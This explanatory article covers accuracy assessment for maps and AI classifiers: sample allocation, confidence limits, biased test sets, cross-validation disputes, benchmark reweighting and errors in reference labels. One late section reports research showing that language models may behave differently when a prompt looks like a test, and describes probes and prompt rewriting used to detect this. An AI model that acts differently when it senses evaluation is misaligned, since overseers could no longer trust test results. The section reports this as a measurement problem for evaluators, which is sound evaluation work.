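To use the formula, the evaluator must guess p, the accuracy she wants to measure. The cautious guess is 0.5 because it gives the largest sample. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, Stehman and Foody calculate that she needs 246 cases if the true accuracy is 80% and 384 if it is 50%. In a stratified design, she can apply the formula to each stratum separately.

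A fixed margin makes less sense for rare things. An estimate that 3% of a country has lost its forest, give or take 2 points, is of little use to anyone. In such cases assessors usually set a target for the standard error, SE, as a fraction of the quantity itself, and use

n = p(1 − p) / SE²

Suppose the target standard error is 10% of the proportion being estimated. A class that covers half the area then requires 100 cases to reach a standard error of 0.05, while one that covers 3% requires 3,233 to reach 0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller class would still run from about 2.4% to 3.6%, because it extends nearly two standard errors each way.

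Neither formula includes the size of the population. Precision depends on the number of cases checked, not the percentage. A random sample of 1,000 gives nearly the same precision for 100,000 reports as for 100 million. The exact variance includes a correction factor, (N − n)/N, where N is the population size, but it matters only when the sample is a large part of the population. When n is 1,000 and N is 100,000, the correction narrows the interval by half a percent. Checking 1% of every pile would give an evaluator 960 cleared reports, which is plenty for many purposes, but only 40 flagged ones.

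A 1979 rule of thumb for map assessment, which Tyukavina and colleagues still consider reasonable, is to check at least 50 cases per stratum. With 50 cases, the standard error of precision is about 7 points if the true value is 60%, and 4 points if it is 90%. For projects where precision matters most, they suggest 75 to 150 cases per stratum.

In practice the budget often sets the sample size, and assessors use the formulas to predict whether the results will be good enough. Stehman and Foody judge a finished assessment by its confidence intervals, not by the planning behind it. They ask whether a user would think differently of the map at one end of the interval than at the other. If the interval for cropland's precision runs from 78% to 85%, most users might not care where in that range the true value lies, but they probably would if it ran from 60% to 85%. When the interval is too wide,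 the assessor can draw more cases.

### Small error rates in large strata

Putting most of the checks where the system reports finding something can be a mistake, as an example from Nepal in the protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues shows. The assessors wanted to estimate how much of the country had lost forest, with a standard error of 10% of the estimate. They divided a map of Nepal into six strata and checked a pilot sample of 100 pixels in each.

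| Stratum on the map | Share of the country | Pilot pixels with forest loss, of 100 | Share of estimated loss | Final sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable non-forest | 46.5% | 1 | 15.8% | 571 |
| Core of stable forest | 17.9% | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Forest loss | 1.6% | 85 | 47.6% | 100 |
| Forest gain | 2.5% | 10 | 8.5% | 100 |
| One-pixel border around loss and gain | 6.6% | 5 | 11.2% | 178 |
| Outer ten pixels of stable forest | 24.9% | 2 | 16.9% | 430 |

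Multiplying each stratum's share of the country by its rate of loss and adding the results gives an estimate that 2.9% of Nepal lost forest. Of the 100 pilot pixels in the area mapped as loss, 85 had lost forest. But that area contained only about 48% of the estimated loss, and the rest was in places where the map showed something else.

The standard error after the pilot was 20.6% of the estimate, twice the target. Most of this uncertainty came from one pixel. The stratum of stable non-forest contains 15.6 million pixels, so each of the 100 sampled there in the pilot represented about 156,000, compared with only about 5,500 for a pixel in the loss stratum. The single stable non-forest pixel with forest loss therefore accounted for almost 16% of all the estimated loss in Nepal, and its stratum contributed about 59% of the variance (the square of the standard error). If the sample had happened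 to include no such pixel, or two, the national estimate would have changed noticeably.

Optimal allocation, also called Neyman allocation, divides a sample so as to make the standard error of one chosen estimate as small as possible. The number of cases in each stratum is proportional to

N√(p(1 − p))

where N is the stratum's size and p is the proportion of its cases in the class of interest. (For overall accuracy, p is the proportion of correct verdicts.) The square root measures how mixed the stratum is. It is largest when p is one half and shrinks slowly as p approaches zero, so a rate of 1% still gives about a fifth of the maximum. A huge stratum with a few errors can therefore need far more checks than a small one with many.

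For Nepal, the calculation gave 1,366 pixels, only about 74 of them in the loss stratum. Three strata already had more pixels from the pilot than the calculation required, so the final sample came to 1,479. A simple random sample would have required about 3,300 pixels for the same standard error.

The calculation also allocated no pixels to the core of stable forest, where the pilot had found no loss. Without the pilot, every pixel there would have had an inclusion probability of zero. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise replacing an observed rate of zero with a small guess, such as 0.0001 or 0.005. For the same target standard error, a guess of 0.005 raises the required total to about 1,700 pixels.

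Missed changes in large strata can prevent a country from collecting payments for reducing deforestation. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that when a country has a lot of intact forest and little change, a few sampled losses that the map missed can make its estimates too uncertain to show a reduction. They propose, among other remedies, splitting the large stable strata. Missed changes tend to lie near the edges of mapped changes, which is why the Nepal design had a separate border stratum. In the pilot, forest loss was five times as common in that stratum as in stable non-forest.

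The inspection evaluator could split her 96,000 cleared reports in a similar way. If the system gives each report a risk score, she could put those that just missed the threshold for a flag in their own stratum. She uses only two strata here to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

### 300 flagged and 700 cleared reports

The evaluator can have engineers judge 1,000 reports. To divide them between the strata, she guesses that 70% of flagged reports and 2% of cleared reports show a serious risk. The flagged stratum then has a value of 4,000 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 1,833, and the cleared stratum has a value of 96,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98), or 13,440. Optimal allocation therefore gives about 120 flagged and 880 cleared reports. Because there are only two classes, this division is best for estimating both overall accuracy and the share of reports that show a serious risk.

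Precision depends only on the flagged reports, so this division isn't the best one for estimating it. For a margin of 5 points on a precision of 70%, she would need to check 323 flagged reports. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest reconciling such aims by taking the larger number for each stratum, which here means 323 flagged and 880 cleared reports, or 1,203 in all. Scaled down to fit her budget, these become about 270 and 730. She rounds in favour of precision and takes 300 and 700.

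| Flagged reports checked | Cleared reports checked | Margin on precision | Margin on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 960 | ±14.2 points | ±1.02 points |
| 120 | 880 | ±8.2 points | ±0.95 points |
| 300 | 700 | ±5.2 points | ±1.02 points |
| 500 | 500 | ±4.0 points | ±1.19 points |

These are the expected 95% margins if her guesses are right. Moving from the optimal division to 300 and 700 widens the margin on overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point and narrows the margin on precision by 3 points. An equal split would narrow the margin on precision by only about one more point, and it would leave fewer checks for the cleared reports, where the missed risks are.

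Olofsson and colleagues make a similar compromise when dividing a sample of 641 pixels among the classes of a hypothetical forest-change map. Deforestation covers 2% of the map, so a sample divided in proportion to area would include only about 13 deforestation pixels. They suggest giving each rare class 50 to 100 pixels and dividing the rest among the common classes by area. In this example, they give each rare class 75.

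The guess about cleared reports can change the plan substantially. If 0.5% of them show a serious risk, the optimal number of flagged reports to check is 213, and if 5% do, it is 81. A small pilot might not improve the guess much. If the true rate is 2%, there is a 36% chance that a pilot of 50 cleared reports contains no serious risk. A bad guess widens the margins of error but doesn't bias the estimates.

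The sample includes 300 of the 4,000 flagged reports, so each flagged report has an inclusion probability of 7.5%. It also includes 700 of the 96,000 cleared reports, so each cleared report has an inclusion probability of about 0.73%. The evaluator records both probabilities with the sample because anyone who analyses the results will need them.

### When a sample contains no errors

Suppose engineers check 100 cleared reports and find no serious risk in any of them. The estimated error rate p is zero, and so is its standard error, because p(1 − p) is zero. The usual confidence interval therefore contains only zero, even though the 100 checks do not prove that the system never misses a serious risk.

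She can set a sensible upper limit on the error rate by finding the rate above which a sample with no errors would be implausible. If the true rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

| Cases checked, none wrong | Upper limit in the CEOS protocol | One-sided 95% limit | Two-sided 95% interval (Clopper–Pearson) |
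|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 10.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |

Tyukavina and colleagues present the limits in the second column as the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals, but these limits are lower than those from standard 95% methods. They are one-sided 90% limits, because each matches the error rate at which a clean sample has a 10% chance of occurring. The one-sided 95% limit uses a 5% chance, and the deliberately cautious Clopper–Pearson method uses 2.5%. An evaluator should state which method she used, and the higher limits are safer when an error could kill someone.

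For the cleared reports, an upper limit of 3.6% would mean that the authority might have filed away nearly 3,500 serious risks, almost as many reports as the system flagged. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 will still contain no serious risks about 13% of the time. When a sample contains none, the one-sided 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared reports involves a serious risk, engineers would have to judge about 3,000 of them and find no serious risks.

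## When the test cases are not a random sample of real use

The evaluator's 1,000 inspection reports can represent the other 99,000 because a computer drew them at random from a complete list. Most people who test AI systems have no such list. They collect questions wherever they can, and many of the cases a buyer cares about haven't happened yet. Results from such a collection can still be useful, but generalising from them requires assumptions that a probability sample does not.

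### Held-out tests and map assessments

Developers usually test a classifier by holding out some of their labelled examples, training it on the rest and checking its answers on the held-out ones. In cross-validation, they divide the examples into several parts, or folds, and hold out each in turn. Tyukavina and colleagues consider such testing useful for choosing between models, tuning them and finding classes with too few training examples, but insist that it does not measure a map's accuracy. The held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so if they were all collected along roads, the test covers only land near roads.

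A held-out test could measure a map's accuracy if all the labelled examples were a probability sample of the mapped area. Tyukavina and colleagues advise against using one even then, because mistakes in the training labels are likely to recur in the test labels. If the inspection system supplier's labellers wrongly thought that corrosion near a weld was harmless, the system would learn their mistake and be marked correct each time it repeated the mistake.

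Both practices are common among current maps. Sialelli and colleagues describe WorldCereal, whose makers checked its cropland layer against a probability sample, and ECHOSAT, a canopy height map whose makers evaluated it against their own test set. Most AI benchmark scores are more like ECHOSAT's results, because nobody drew the questions at random from a defined population of uses.

### Class proportions in a test set

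A test set can contain only realistic cases and still mix them in unrealistic proportions. In *The illusion of success*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) scored the same map against test sets that differed only in their ratio of positive to negative cases. Precision and overall accuracy rose with the share of positives, while recall hardly changed. They then derived correction formulas and applied them to 42 published maps. Nearly 60% of the maps had precision overestimated by 10%, and about four had it overestimated by more than 25%.

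The inspection system shows why this happens. If the evaluator's planning guesses are right, 2,800 of the 4,000 flagged reports and 1,920 of the 96,000 cleared ones show a serious risk. The system therefore flags 59% of the risky reports and 1.3% of the safe ones. Suppose the supplier tests the system on 500 risky and 500 safe reports, and it again flags 59% of the risky ones and 1.3% of the safe ones.

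| | All 100,000 reports | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of serious risk | 4.7% | 50% |
| Recall | 59% | 59% |
| Precision | 70% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 79% |

With prevalence π, recall r and a share f of safe reports that the system flags, precision is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The balanced test has few safe reports to cause false alarms, so nearly every flag is correct. Recall stays the same because it depends only on the risky reports. Overall accuracy falls, unlike in the study by Xiao and colleagues, because this system is right more often about safe reports than risky ones.

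An evaluator who knows the real prevalence can use it in the formula to correct the supplier's precision. The correction assumes that the risky and safe reports in the test are each as hard to recognise as those in real use. If the supplier chose obvious examples of danger, r will be too high, which makes the corrected precision too high.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Map makers disagree about how to test a map when they have only the data they trained it on. Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon showed opposite patterns in central Africa, although the models behind both had good validation statistics. This led Ploton, Mortier and colleagues to suspect the tests, as they explain in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020).

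Researchers used forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries to calculate the biomass of about 60,000 pixels, each a kilometre across. They then trained a model to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data. When they held out pixels at random for testing, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they held out whole geographical clusters, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average biomass for every pixel gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

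Biomass in these forests is similar over distances of up to about 120 kilometres, and a pixel held out at random usually had training pixels nearby. The model could therefore do well by inferring a pixel's approximate location. A model given only the coordinates did about as well. When Ploton and colleagues removed all training pixels within 50 kilometres of a test pixel, R² dropped to about 0.15, and with a radius above 100 kilometres it was practically zero. They concluded that random cross-validation is invalid for such data.

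Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with a simulation in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, which let them calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew training samples of 500 cells in three ways, 500 times each, and compared each testing method's estimate of the error with the real error.

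| Training cells | Random cross-validation | Spatial cross-validation | Separate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| At random | Nearly unbiased | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |
| In clusters | Too optimistic | Too pessimistic | Unbiased |

Spatial cross-validation tests a model only in places far from its training data, but much of the map may be close to that data. Wadoux and colleagues therefore recommend a fresh probability sample, which includes places near the training data in proportion to their share of the map.

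The two sets of results are compatible, because Ploton's team had dense clusters of data with large gaps between them, and Wadoux's team also found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation and added intermediate cases and one in which the model had to predict for an entirely new region. They found random cross-validation suitable when training points are spread at random over the mapped area, and spatial cross-validation better suited to new regions. Most real projects fall between these two cases. Linnenbrink's team recommends choosing folds so that test points are about as far from the training points as the map's pixels are, but accepts that an independent probability sample is the ideal.

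An AI evaluator has to make a similar choice when splitting inspection reports into training and test sets, and she needs to know where the system will be used to choose sensibly. If next year's reports will come mostly from sites that are already in the training data, holding out whole sites will underestimate how well the system will perform. If the authority is about to take over another region, a random split will overestimate it.

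### Crop labels from convenient places

Moving test points further from training points doesn't help if the whole collection misses certain kinds of land. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measured how much damage such gaps do. Field teams often label crops from a vehicle, avoid high or steep ground, skip small parcels, or stay within one pilot region. The researchers simulated six such habits in five European regions where farmers' subsidy declarations identify the crop on every declared parcel, so the classifier's true performance was known.

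In each run, the team drew 1,000 labelled parcels following one sampling habit, trained classifiers to separate the region's most common crop from all others, and compared the cross-validation score with the true score. Both scores were macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

Favouring large parcels inflated macro-F1 by up to 0.20, and sampling only within a pilot region inflated it by up to 0.17. Favouring parcels near roads changed it by at most about 0.02 in either direction. A biased sample distorts the score only if the classifier does better or worse on the parcels the sample leaves out.

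To correct the score, Zaytar and colleagues give more weight to labels from under-represented kinds of land. They train a second model to tell labelled parcels from a random sample of the whole region, using features from satellite images. If that model puts the probability that a parcel belongs to the labelled group at q, the parcel gets the weight

w = (1 − q) / q

A parcel with q = 0.9 is of a kind the field team visited often, so it gets a weight of only about 0.11. A parcel with q = 0.1 gets a weight of 9. For each method, the table gives the average overestimate of macro-F1 that remained under the most harmful habit in each region. Negative numbers are underestimates.

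| Method | Vaucluse | Goriška | Bouches-du-Rhône | Hérault | Osnabrück |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.170 | 0.192 | 0.111 | 0.119 | 0.026 |
| Holding out 5 km blocks | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.010 |
| Folds matched by distance | 0.158 | 0.186 | −0.035 | 0.118 | 0.024 |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.067 | 0.058 | −0.032 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Weights plus predictions for unlabelled parcels | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

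Matching folds by distance, which Linnenbrink and colleagues favour, did little to reduce the three largest errors. Using the classifier's predictions for unlabelled parcels gave little benefit beyond the weights. The team expected large errors in these regions, so the uncorrected figures are probably worse than usual.

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, since a few labels may end up deciding it. The effective sample size, which measures this loss, is

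(Σw)² / Σw²

If 990 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 40. In the simulations, the exact weights, which no real evaluator would know, left the least bias on average. But individual runs were slightly less accurate with the exact weights than with the estimated weights, because the exact weights relied on fewer labels.

Zaytar and colleagues also tried the method in Kenya, on labels from helmet cameras worn by people travelling by road. Each photograph supplied one crop label, for the field, and one non-crop label, for the camera's position on the road. Random cross-validation gave a macro-F1 of 0.93, apparently because telling a field from a road is easy. But trees cover 44% of the region, and the labels under-represent them. The weighted estimate was 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.82. This estimate is rough,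 because its effective sample size was 20 out of 2,478 labels, but it is good evidence that 0.93 was too high for the region.

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of land that have no labelled parcels. It also assumes that, among parcels with the same satellite features, the classifier has the same error rate whether or not a field team visited them.

### Should the test include training cases?

Map assessors and AI evaluators treat training cases in opposite ways, both for good reasons. Tyukavina and colleagues keep training locations in the population being assessed, because people will use the map there too. An assessor who excludes them, or a buffer around them, can make a claim only about the remaining land. But when training and reference data come from the same clusters, such as a limited set of high-resolution images, they advise using each cluster for either training or reference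 data, not both, because the reference points would otherwise lie closer to the training points than the map's pixels generally do.

AI evaluators exclude training cases because they usually want to know how a system will do on new ones. For the inspection system, whether to exclude them depends on how the result will be used. Under the planning guesses, the system gets 3,120 of last year's 100,000 verdicts wrong, or 3.1%. Suppose the supplier had trained it on half of those reports and it got all of that half right. All the errors would then be in the other 50,000, where the error rate would be 6.2%. An authority should use 3.1% when judging how far to trust last year's files, but 6.2% is the better guide when deciding whether to use the system next year.

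With large language models, the evaluator may not know which cases to exclude. Developers train these models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes from three experiments that benchmark scores mix generalisation with memory of the questions, the answer options and online discussion of them. If a model has memorised 20% of a benchmark and can answer 60% of the rest, it scores 68% overall.

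Evaluators can protect against contamination by using recent or secret questions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, cite LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on datasets that their developers cannot see. But even a secret, uncontaminated benchmark may have the wrong mix of cases, and outsiders can't judge whether hidden questions resemble their own use. Map assessors face less of a conflict between preventing contamination and letting outsiders check the data, and Tyukavina and colleagues urge them to publish their reference data.

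### Matching test cases to real use

The most direct remedy is to draw test cases at random from a log of people's past requests to the system. Such a sample supports the same kind of claim as a sample of pixels, but only about the period the log covers, because later requests may differ. Logs also omit tasks that people have stopped bringing to the system because it did them badly, and a new product has no log. Where privacy rules prevent experts from reading the requests, an evaluator may still be able to count how many fall into each category.

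She can use those counts to reweight an existing benchmark. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends multiplying the score in each domain by that domain's share of real use and adding the results. Suppose the inspection system's supplier reports 97.1% accuracy on a test set in which 5% of the reports are handwritten, with 98% accuracy on typed reports and 80% on handwritten ones. For another authority, where 30% of reports are handwritten, the reweighted figure is

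0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% = 92.6%

That authority should expect about two and a half times as many errors as the supplier's figure implies. If usage data are unavailable, the same paper suggests reporting how much the error rate varies between domains.

Reweighting can change which system ranks first. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared combinations of models and prompting methods using several sets of benchmark weights. The larger Gemma-4-26B-A4B led under the study's own weights and under weights favouring science or mathematics questions. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B, with worked examples in its prompt, led when all benchmarks counted equally or when TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, counted most. An evaluator who sets the weights after seeing the scores can therefore choose ones that put a preferred system first.

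A benchmark can differ from real use in difficulty as well as subject. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures this mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the questions would have to move along a difficulty scale to turn the benchmark's mix into the target's. For example, easy questions might sit at 0.2 and hard ones at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a benchmark is half easy and half hard but real use is 80% easy, 30% of the questions have to move from 0.8 to 0.2, so the distance is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

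Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B on the easy questions and 20 points lower on the hard ones. Model B wins the benchmark by 5 points, but model A is 4 points better in real use. This 9-point distortion equals the distance, 0.18, multiplied by the rate at which the difference between the models changes with difficulty, 50 points over the whole scale. In general, the distortion can be no larger than the distance multiplied by the fastest such rate. An evaluator needs to know how difficult real requests are to calculate this limit.

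When the mix of subjects in real use is unknown, giving every subject equal weight can change the overall score, but it does not necessarily bring the test closer to what a particular buyer needs. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measured how evenly models performed across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, removing questions from over-represented subdomains changed the overall scores substantially.

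### Stating assumptions or narrowing the claim

Stehman and Foody say that an assessor without a probability sample needs model-based or Bayesian inference. Model-based inference justifies generalising by using a statistical model of how errors arise, rather than by relying on how the cases were selected. Tyukavina and colleagues accept model-based inference as statistically valid but note that map assessors have seldom used it to estimate accuracy.

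In its February 2026 report, NIST applied generalized linear mixed models to AI benchmarks. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. The analyst can then estimate which questions are hardest and how accurate the language model would be on questions outside the benchmark. But if the benchmark questions are unlike the ones users ask, the statistical model describes the wrong population of questions, and the analyst can't detect this from the benchmark data alone.

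*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) assumes covariate shift, which means that real use may contain a different mix of case profiles from the test, but the distribution of outcomes for any given profile stays the same. It also requires every profile that occurs in real use to have a chance of occurring in the test. The covariate shift assumption would fail for the supplier's handwritten reports if the test set contained only neat handwriting and the profile recorded only that a report was handwritten. An evaluator could check this by having engineers judge a small random sample of the authority's own handwritten reports.

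If she can't defend such an assumption, she can narrow the claim. Tyukavina and colleagues allow an assessor to redefine the population as the units that had some chance of selection, though they consider this less satisfactory. The Kenyan labels might then support a statement about fields and roads along the routes that the camera wearers travelled. For an AI benchmark without a defensible link to real use, the narrow claim is that the system answered a certain share of its questions correctly. A developer can still use that claim to check whether a change broke something, but a buyer can't predict an error rate from it.

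### Systems that recognise a test

All these corrections assume that a system would treat a case the same way whether it came from an evaluator or a user. A pixel's label on a finished map does not change when an assessor selects it, but a language model may respond differently if something in a prompt indicates a test. Reweighting cannot correct for this because it adjusts only the mix of cases. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) tried to make test prompts more realistic. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to sort prompts into test-like and deployment-like ones. Targeted rewriting raised the deployment-like share from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random rewriting left it at 15.1%. The probe still classified nearly three-quarters of the targeted rewrites as test-like. This classification does not prove that a model behaves differently on those prompts,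 so an evaluator also has to compare its behaviour on the original and rewritten versions. Replaying real requests from a log, with their original wording and files, removes some of the clues, although a simulated environment around them may still indicate a test.

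## Establishing the correct answers

The evaluator has drawn 300 flagged reports and 700 cleared ones. Engineers then decide which of the 1,000 show a serious risk, and she will score the system against their conclusions. If an engineer gets a report wrong, the evaluator may count the system's correct verdict as an error or overlook a real error. She therefore writes a response design before anyone starts labelling. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a response design as a how-to manual for interpreters, with definitions of typical cases and rules for uncertain ones.

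### Writing the response design

The manual starts with the evidence engineers may use, which should be better than the evidence the system had. Map assessors who lack finer images than those used to make the map can have people study the same images more carefully than a program can. In this case, the engineers can consult the maintenance log and, if necessary, visit the site.

The engineers should have the same kinds of evidence for every report. It would save money to use the authority's existing site visits for the 300 flagged reports and judge the 700 cleared ones on paper, but the engineers would then recognise serious risks more reliably among the flagged reports, and the system's recall would look better than it is. The evaluator's rule about visiting doubtful sites therefore applies to both groups. The engineers also record the date of each visit, because a visit in June is weak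 evidence about a report from March if someone repaired the vessel in between.

Borderline cases, many of which are mixed pixels on a map, also need rules. If a map gives each pixel the class that covers most of it, and a pixel is 51% grass and 49% trees, an interpreter who checks a dozen points inside it could easily choose the wrong class. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019), in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*, point out that this can happen even if she identifies every point correctly. They also list inattention and misreading of the image as sources of error. In simulations on a detailed map of Wallonia, Belgium, they added points to a pixel only until its class was clear enough, which cut the labelling work by 50% to 75% because obvious pixels needed few points.

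The evaluator can divide the engineers' time in the same way, having them decide obvious reports quickly and gather more evidence for doubtful ones. She also needs rules for recurring problems. For example, if an inspector mentions corrosion without recording its depth, the engineers look for the last measurement in the log and visit the site if there is none. She tries the rules on 20 reports from outside the sample and rewrites any rule that two engineers interpret differently.

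The engineers should not know the system's verdicts, so she removes them from the files and shuffles the two piles together so that nobody can guess a verdict from a report's position. Tyukavina and colleagues grade independence with one to three stars. A map maker who tests a map on held-back training data gets one star at most. Three stars require a reference sample separate from the training sample, interpreters who don't know the map's labels, and an assessor independent of the map maker. The inspection system's supplier could therefore earn at most two stars for its own test, even if it hid the verdicts from its staff.

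Two engineers label each report separately, then discuss the reports on which they differ until they agree. Map assessors widely use this consensus method. Another option is a majority vote, but Tyukavina and colleagues cite work by McRoberts and colleagues in which majority labels produced more bias when there were fewer interpreters or when the interpreters tended to make the same mistakes. The evaluator keeps the engineers' first labels because she can't tell from the final ones how often the engineers disagreed. If she can't have two engineers label every report, she can have a second engineer label a random subsample and include the variation between the two engineers' labels in her margins of error.

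Finally, each engineer marks every label as high or low confidence. Low-confidence reports get more attention but stay in the sample. Suppose a system is right about 98% of clear cases and 70% of unclear ones, and 10% of cases are unclear. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, but an evaluator who dropped the unclear cases would report 98%. An engineer may also record a second-choice label, which the evaluator can use to show how uncertain the reference labels are. She should not count a verdict as correct just because it matches a second choice.

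### How often experts disagree

Experts often label the same image differently. In a 2004 study of the Brazilian Amazon by Powell and colleagues, interpreters disagreed on about 30% of cases, according to Tyukavina and colleagues. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) gives the average agreement in the same study as 86%. The two figures may measure different things. If five people label every case and one of them dissents on 30% of cases, pairs of labelers still agree 88% of the time on average.

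Classes differ widely in ways the averages don't show. The table adds figures from Pengra and colleagues' (2020) comparison of interpreters' labels for several kinds of land cover and from Dell and colleagues' (2022) study of Antarctic ice shelves.

| Study | Class | Agreement between interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues | Primary forest | 92.1% |
| Powell and colleagues | Second-growth forest | 48.8% |
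| Pengra and colleagues | All classes | 88% |
| Pengra and colleagues | Water | 94% |
| Pengra and colleagues | Disturbed land | 46% |
| Dell and colleagues | Ponded water | 78% |
| Dell and colleagues | Slush | 71% |

In the study by Pengra and colleagues, interpreters generally agreed more about common classes than about rare ones. This is a problem for people who track deforestation, because the class they care about, disturbed land, is rare. For the same reason, an evaluator should report how often engineers agreed about serious risks as well as how often they agreed overall.

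Agreement also differs from accuracy. If two engineers are each right 90% of the time and err independently on a yes-or-no question, they agree on 82% of reports (0.9² + 0.1²), which understates their accuracy. If they learned the same wrong rule, they could almost always agree and still both be wrong.

### Foody's calculation

Small errors in the reference labels can noticeably distort the results. Tyukavina and colleagues repeat an example from Foody's *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (2010). A class has a prevalence of 20%, the classifier labels 90% of the cases in each class correctly, and the reference labels are correct for 95%. The errors are independent, so within each true class, the reference labels are wrong equally often whether the classifier is right or wrong.

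Out of 1,000 cases, 200 belong to the class. The classifier finds 180 of them and wrongly assigns 80 of the other 800 to the class. Its true precision is therefore 180/260, or 69.2%, and its true recall is 90%.

The reference labels put 190 of the 200 in the class and wrongly add 40 of the 800. The class appears to have 230 members, a prevalence of 23%. The classifier and the reference labels both assign a case to the class in two situations:

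- The case belongs to the class and both are right: 200 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 171 cases.
- The case does not belong and both are wrong: 800 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 4 cases.

That makes 175 apparent successes. Apparent precision is 175/260, or 67.3%, and apparent recall is 175/230, or 76.1%.

Recall falls so far because the reference labels wrongly add 40 cases to the class. The classifier correctly rejects 36 of them, but an assessor counts these as misses, so only 19 of the 55 apparent misses are real. The problem gets worse as the class gets rarer, because there are more non-members to mislabel for each true member. In Foody's 2024 simulations, a classifier with a true recall of 85% appeared to have a recall of only 15% when the class was very rare, because almost all the cases the reference labels put in the class did not belong there.

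The inspection evaluator has this problem with her 700 cleared reports. If her planning guess is right, about 14 of them show a serious risk and 686 do not. Suppose the engineers mislabel 1% of reports, in either direction. They will wrongly call about seven of the safe reports serious, so she will count about 21 missed risks instead of 14. The system's recall will appear to be about 49% instead of 59%, while its precision will hardly change.

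She should therefore have engineers recheck every serious risk they find among the cleared reports. However, the engineers disagreed with the system on all of these reports, so any correction can only raise the system's score. To avoid favoring the system, she should also have them recheck a random sample of the reports on which they agreed with it, without telling them which group each report comes from.

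### Shared errors

Errors in the reference labels that are independent of the system's errors usually make the system look worse, because a correct verdict counts as an error when the label is wrong. But they can make low precision look higher. If the reference labels are 95% accurate for both classes, a true precision of 20% appears as 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 23%, because more false alarms count as correct detections than correct detections count as false alarms.

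Errors that the system and the reference labels share have the opposite effect, because the assessor counts agreement on a wrong answer as a success. We can see how large this effect can be by keeping the numbers from Foody's example but assuming that every reference error falls on a case the classifier also gets wrong.

| | True value | Independent reference errors | Fully shared reference errors |
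|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 67.3% | 84.6% |
| Recall | 90% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The reference labels are equally accurate in the last two columns, so their error rate alone doesn't show which way they distort the results. In one of Foody's 2010 scenarios, a 10% error rate lowered estimated recall by 18.5% when errors were independent and raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated.

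Shared errors can also change which system appears best. In *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data*, Radoux and Bogaert (2020) simulated six maps of known accuracy and scored them against several flawed reference sets. To make a reference set share errors with one map, they copied the map's wrong labels into the set at half the points the map had wrong. The two reference sets below are both about 90% accurate.

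| True accuracy of the map | Score with independent errors | Score when the reference shares errors with the weakest map |
|---|---|---|
| 79.8% | 72.2% | 89.8% |
| 80.8% | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| 83.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 92.0% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| 92.4% | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| 93.3% | 84.2% | 84.2% |

Errors in the reference set that were independent of the maps' errors lowered every score but kept the maps in the right order. When the reference set shared the weakest map's errors, however, that map ranked first. Radoux and Bogaert repeated the test for each of the six maps, using a reference set that shared that map's errors, and it ranked first every time. An authority that compares two suppliers should therefore not let the engineers use either supplier's system when they write their labels.

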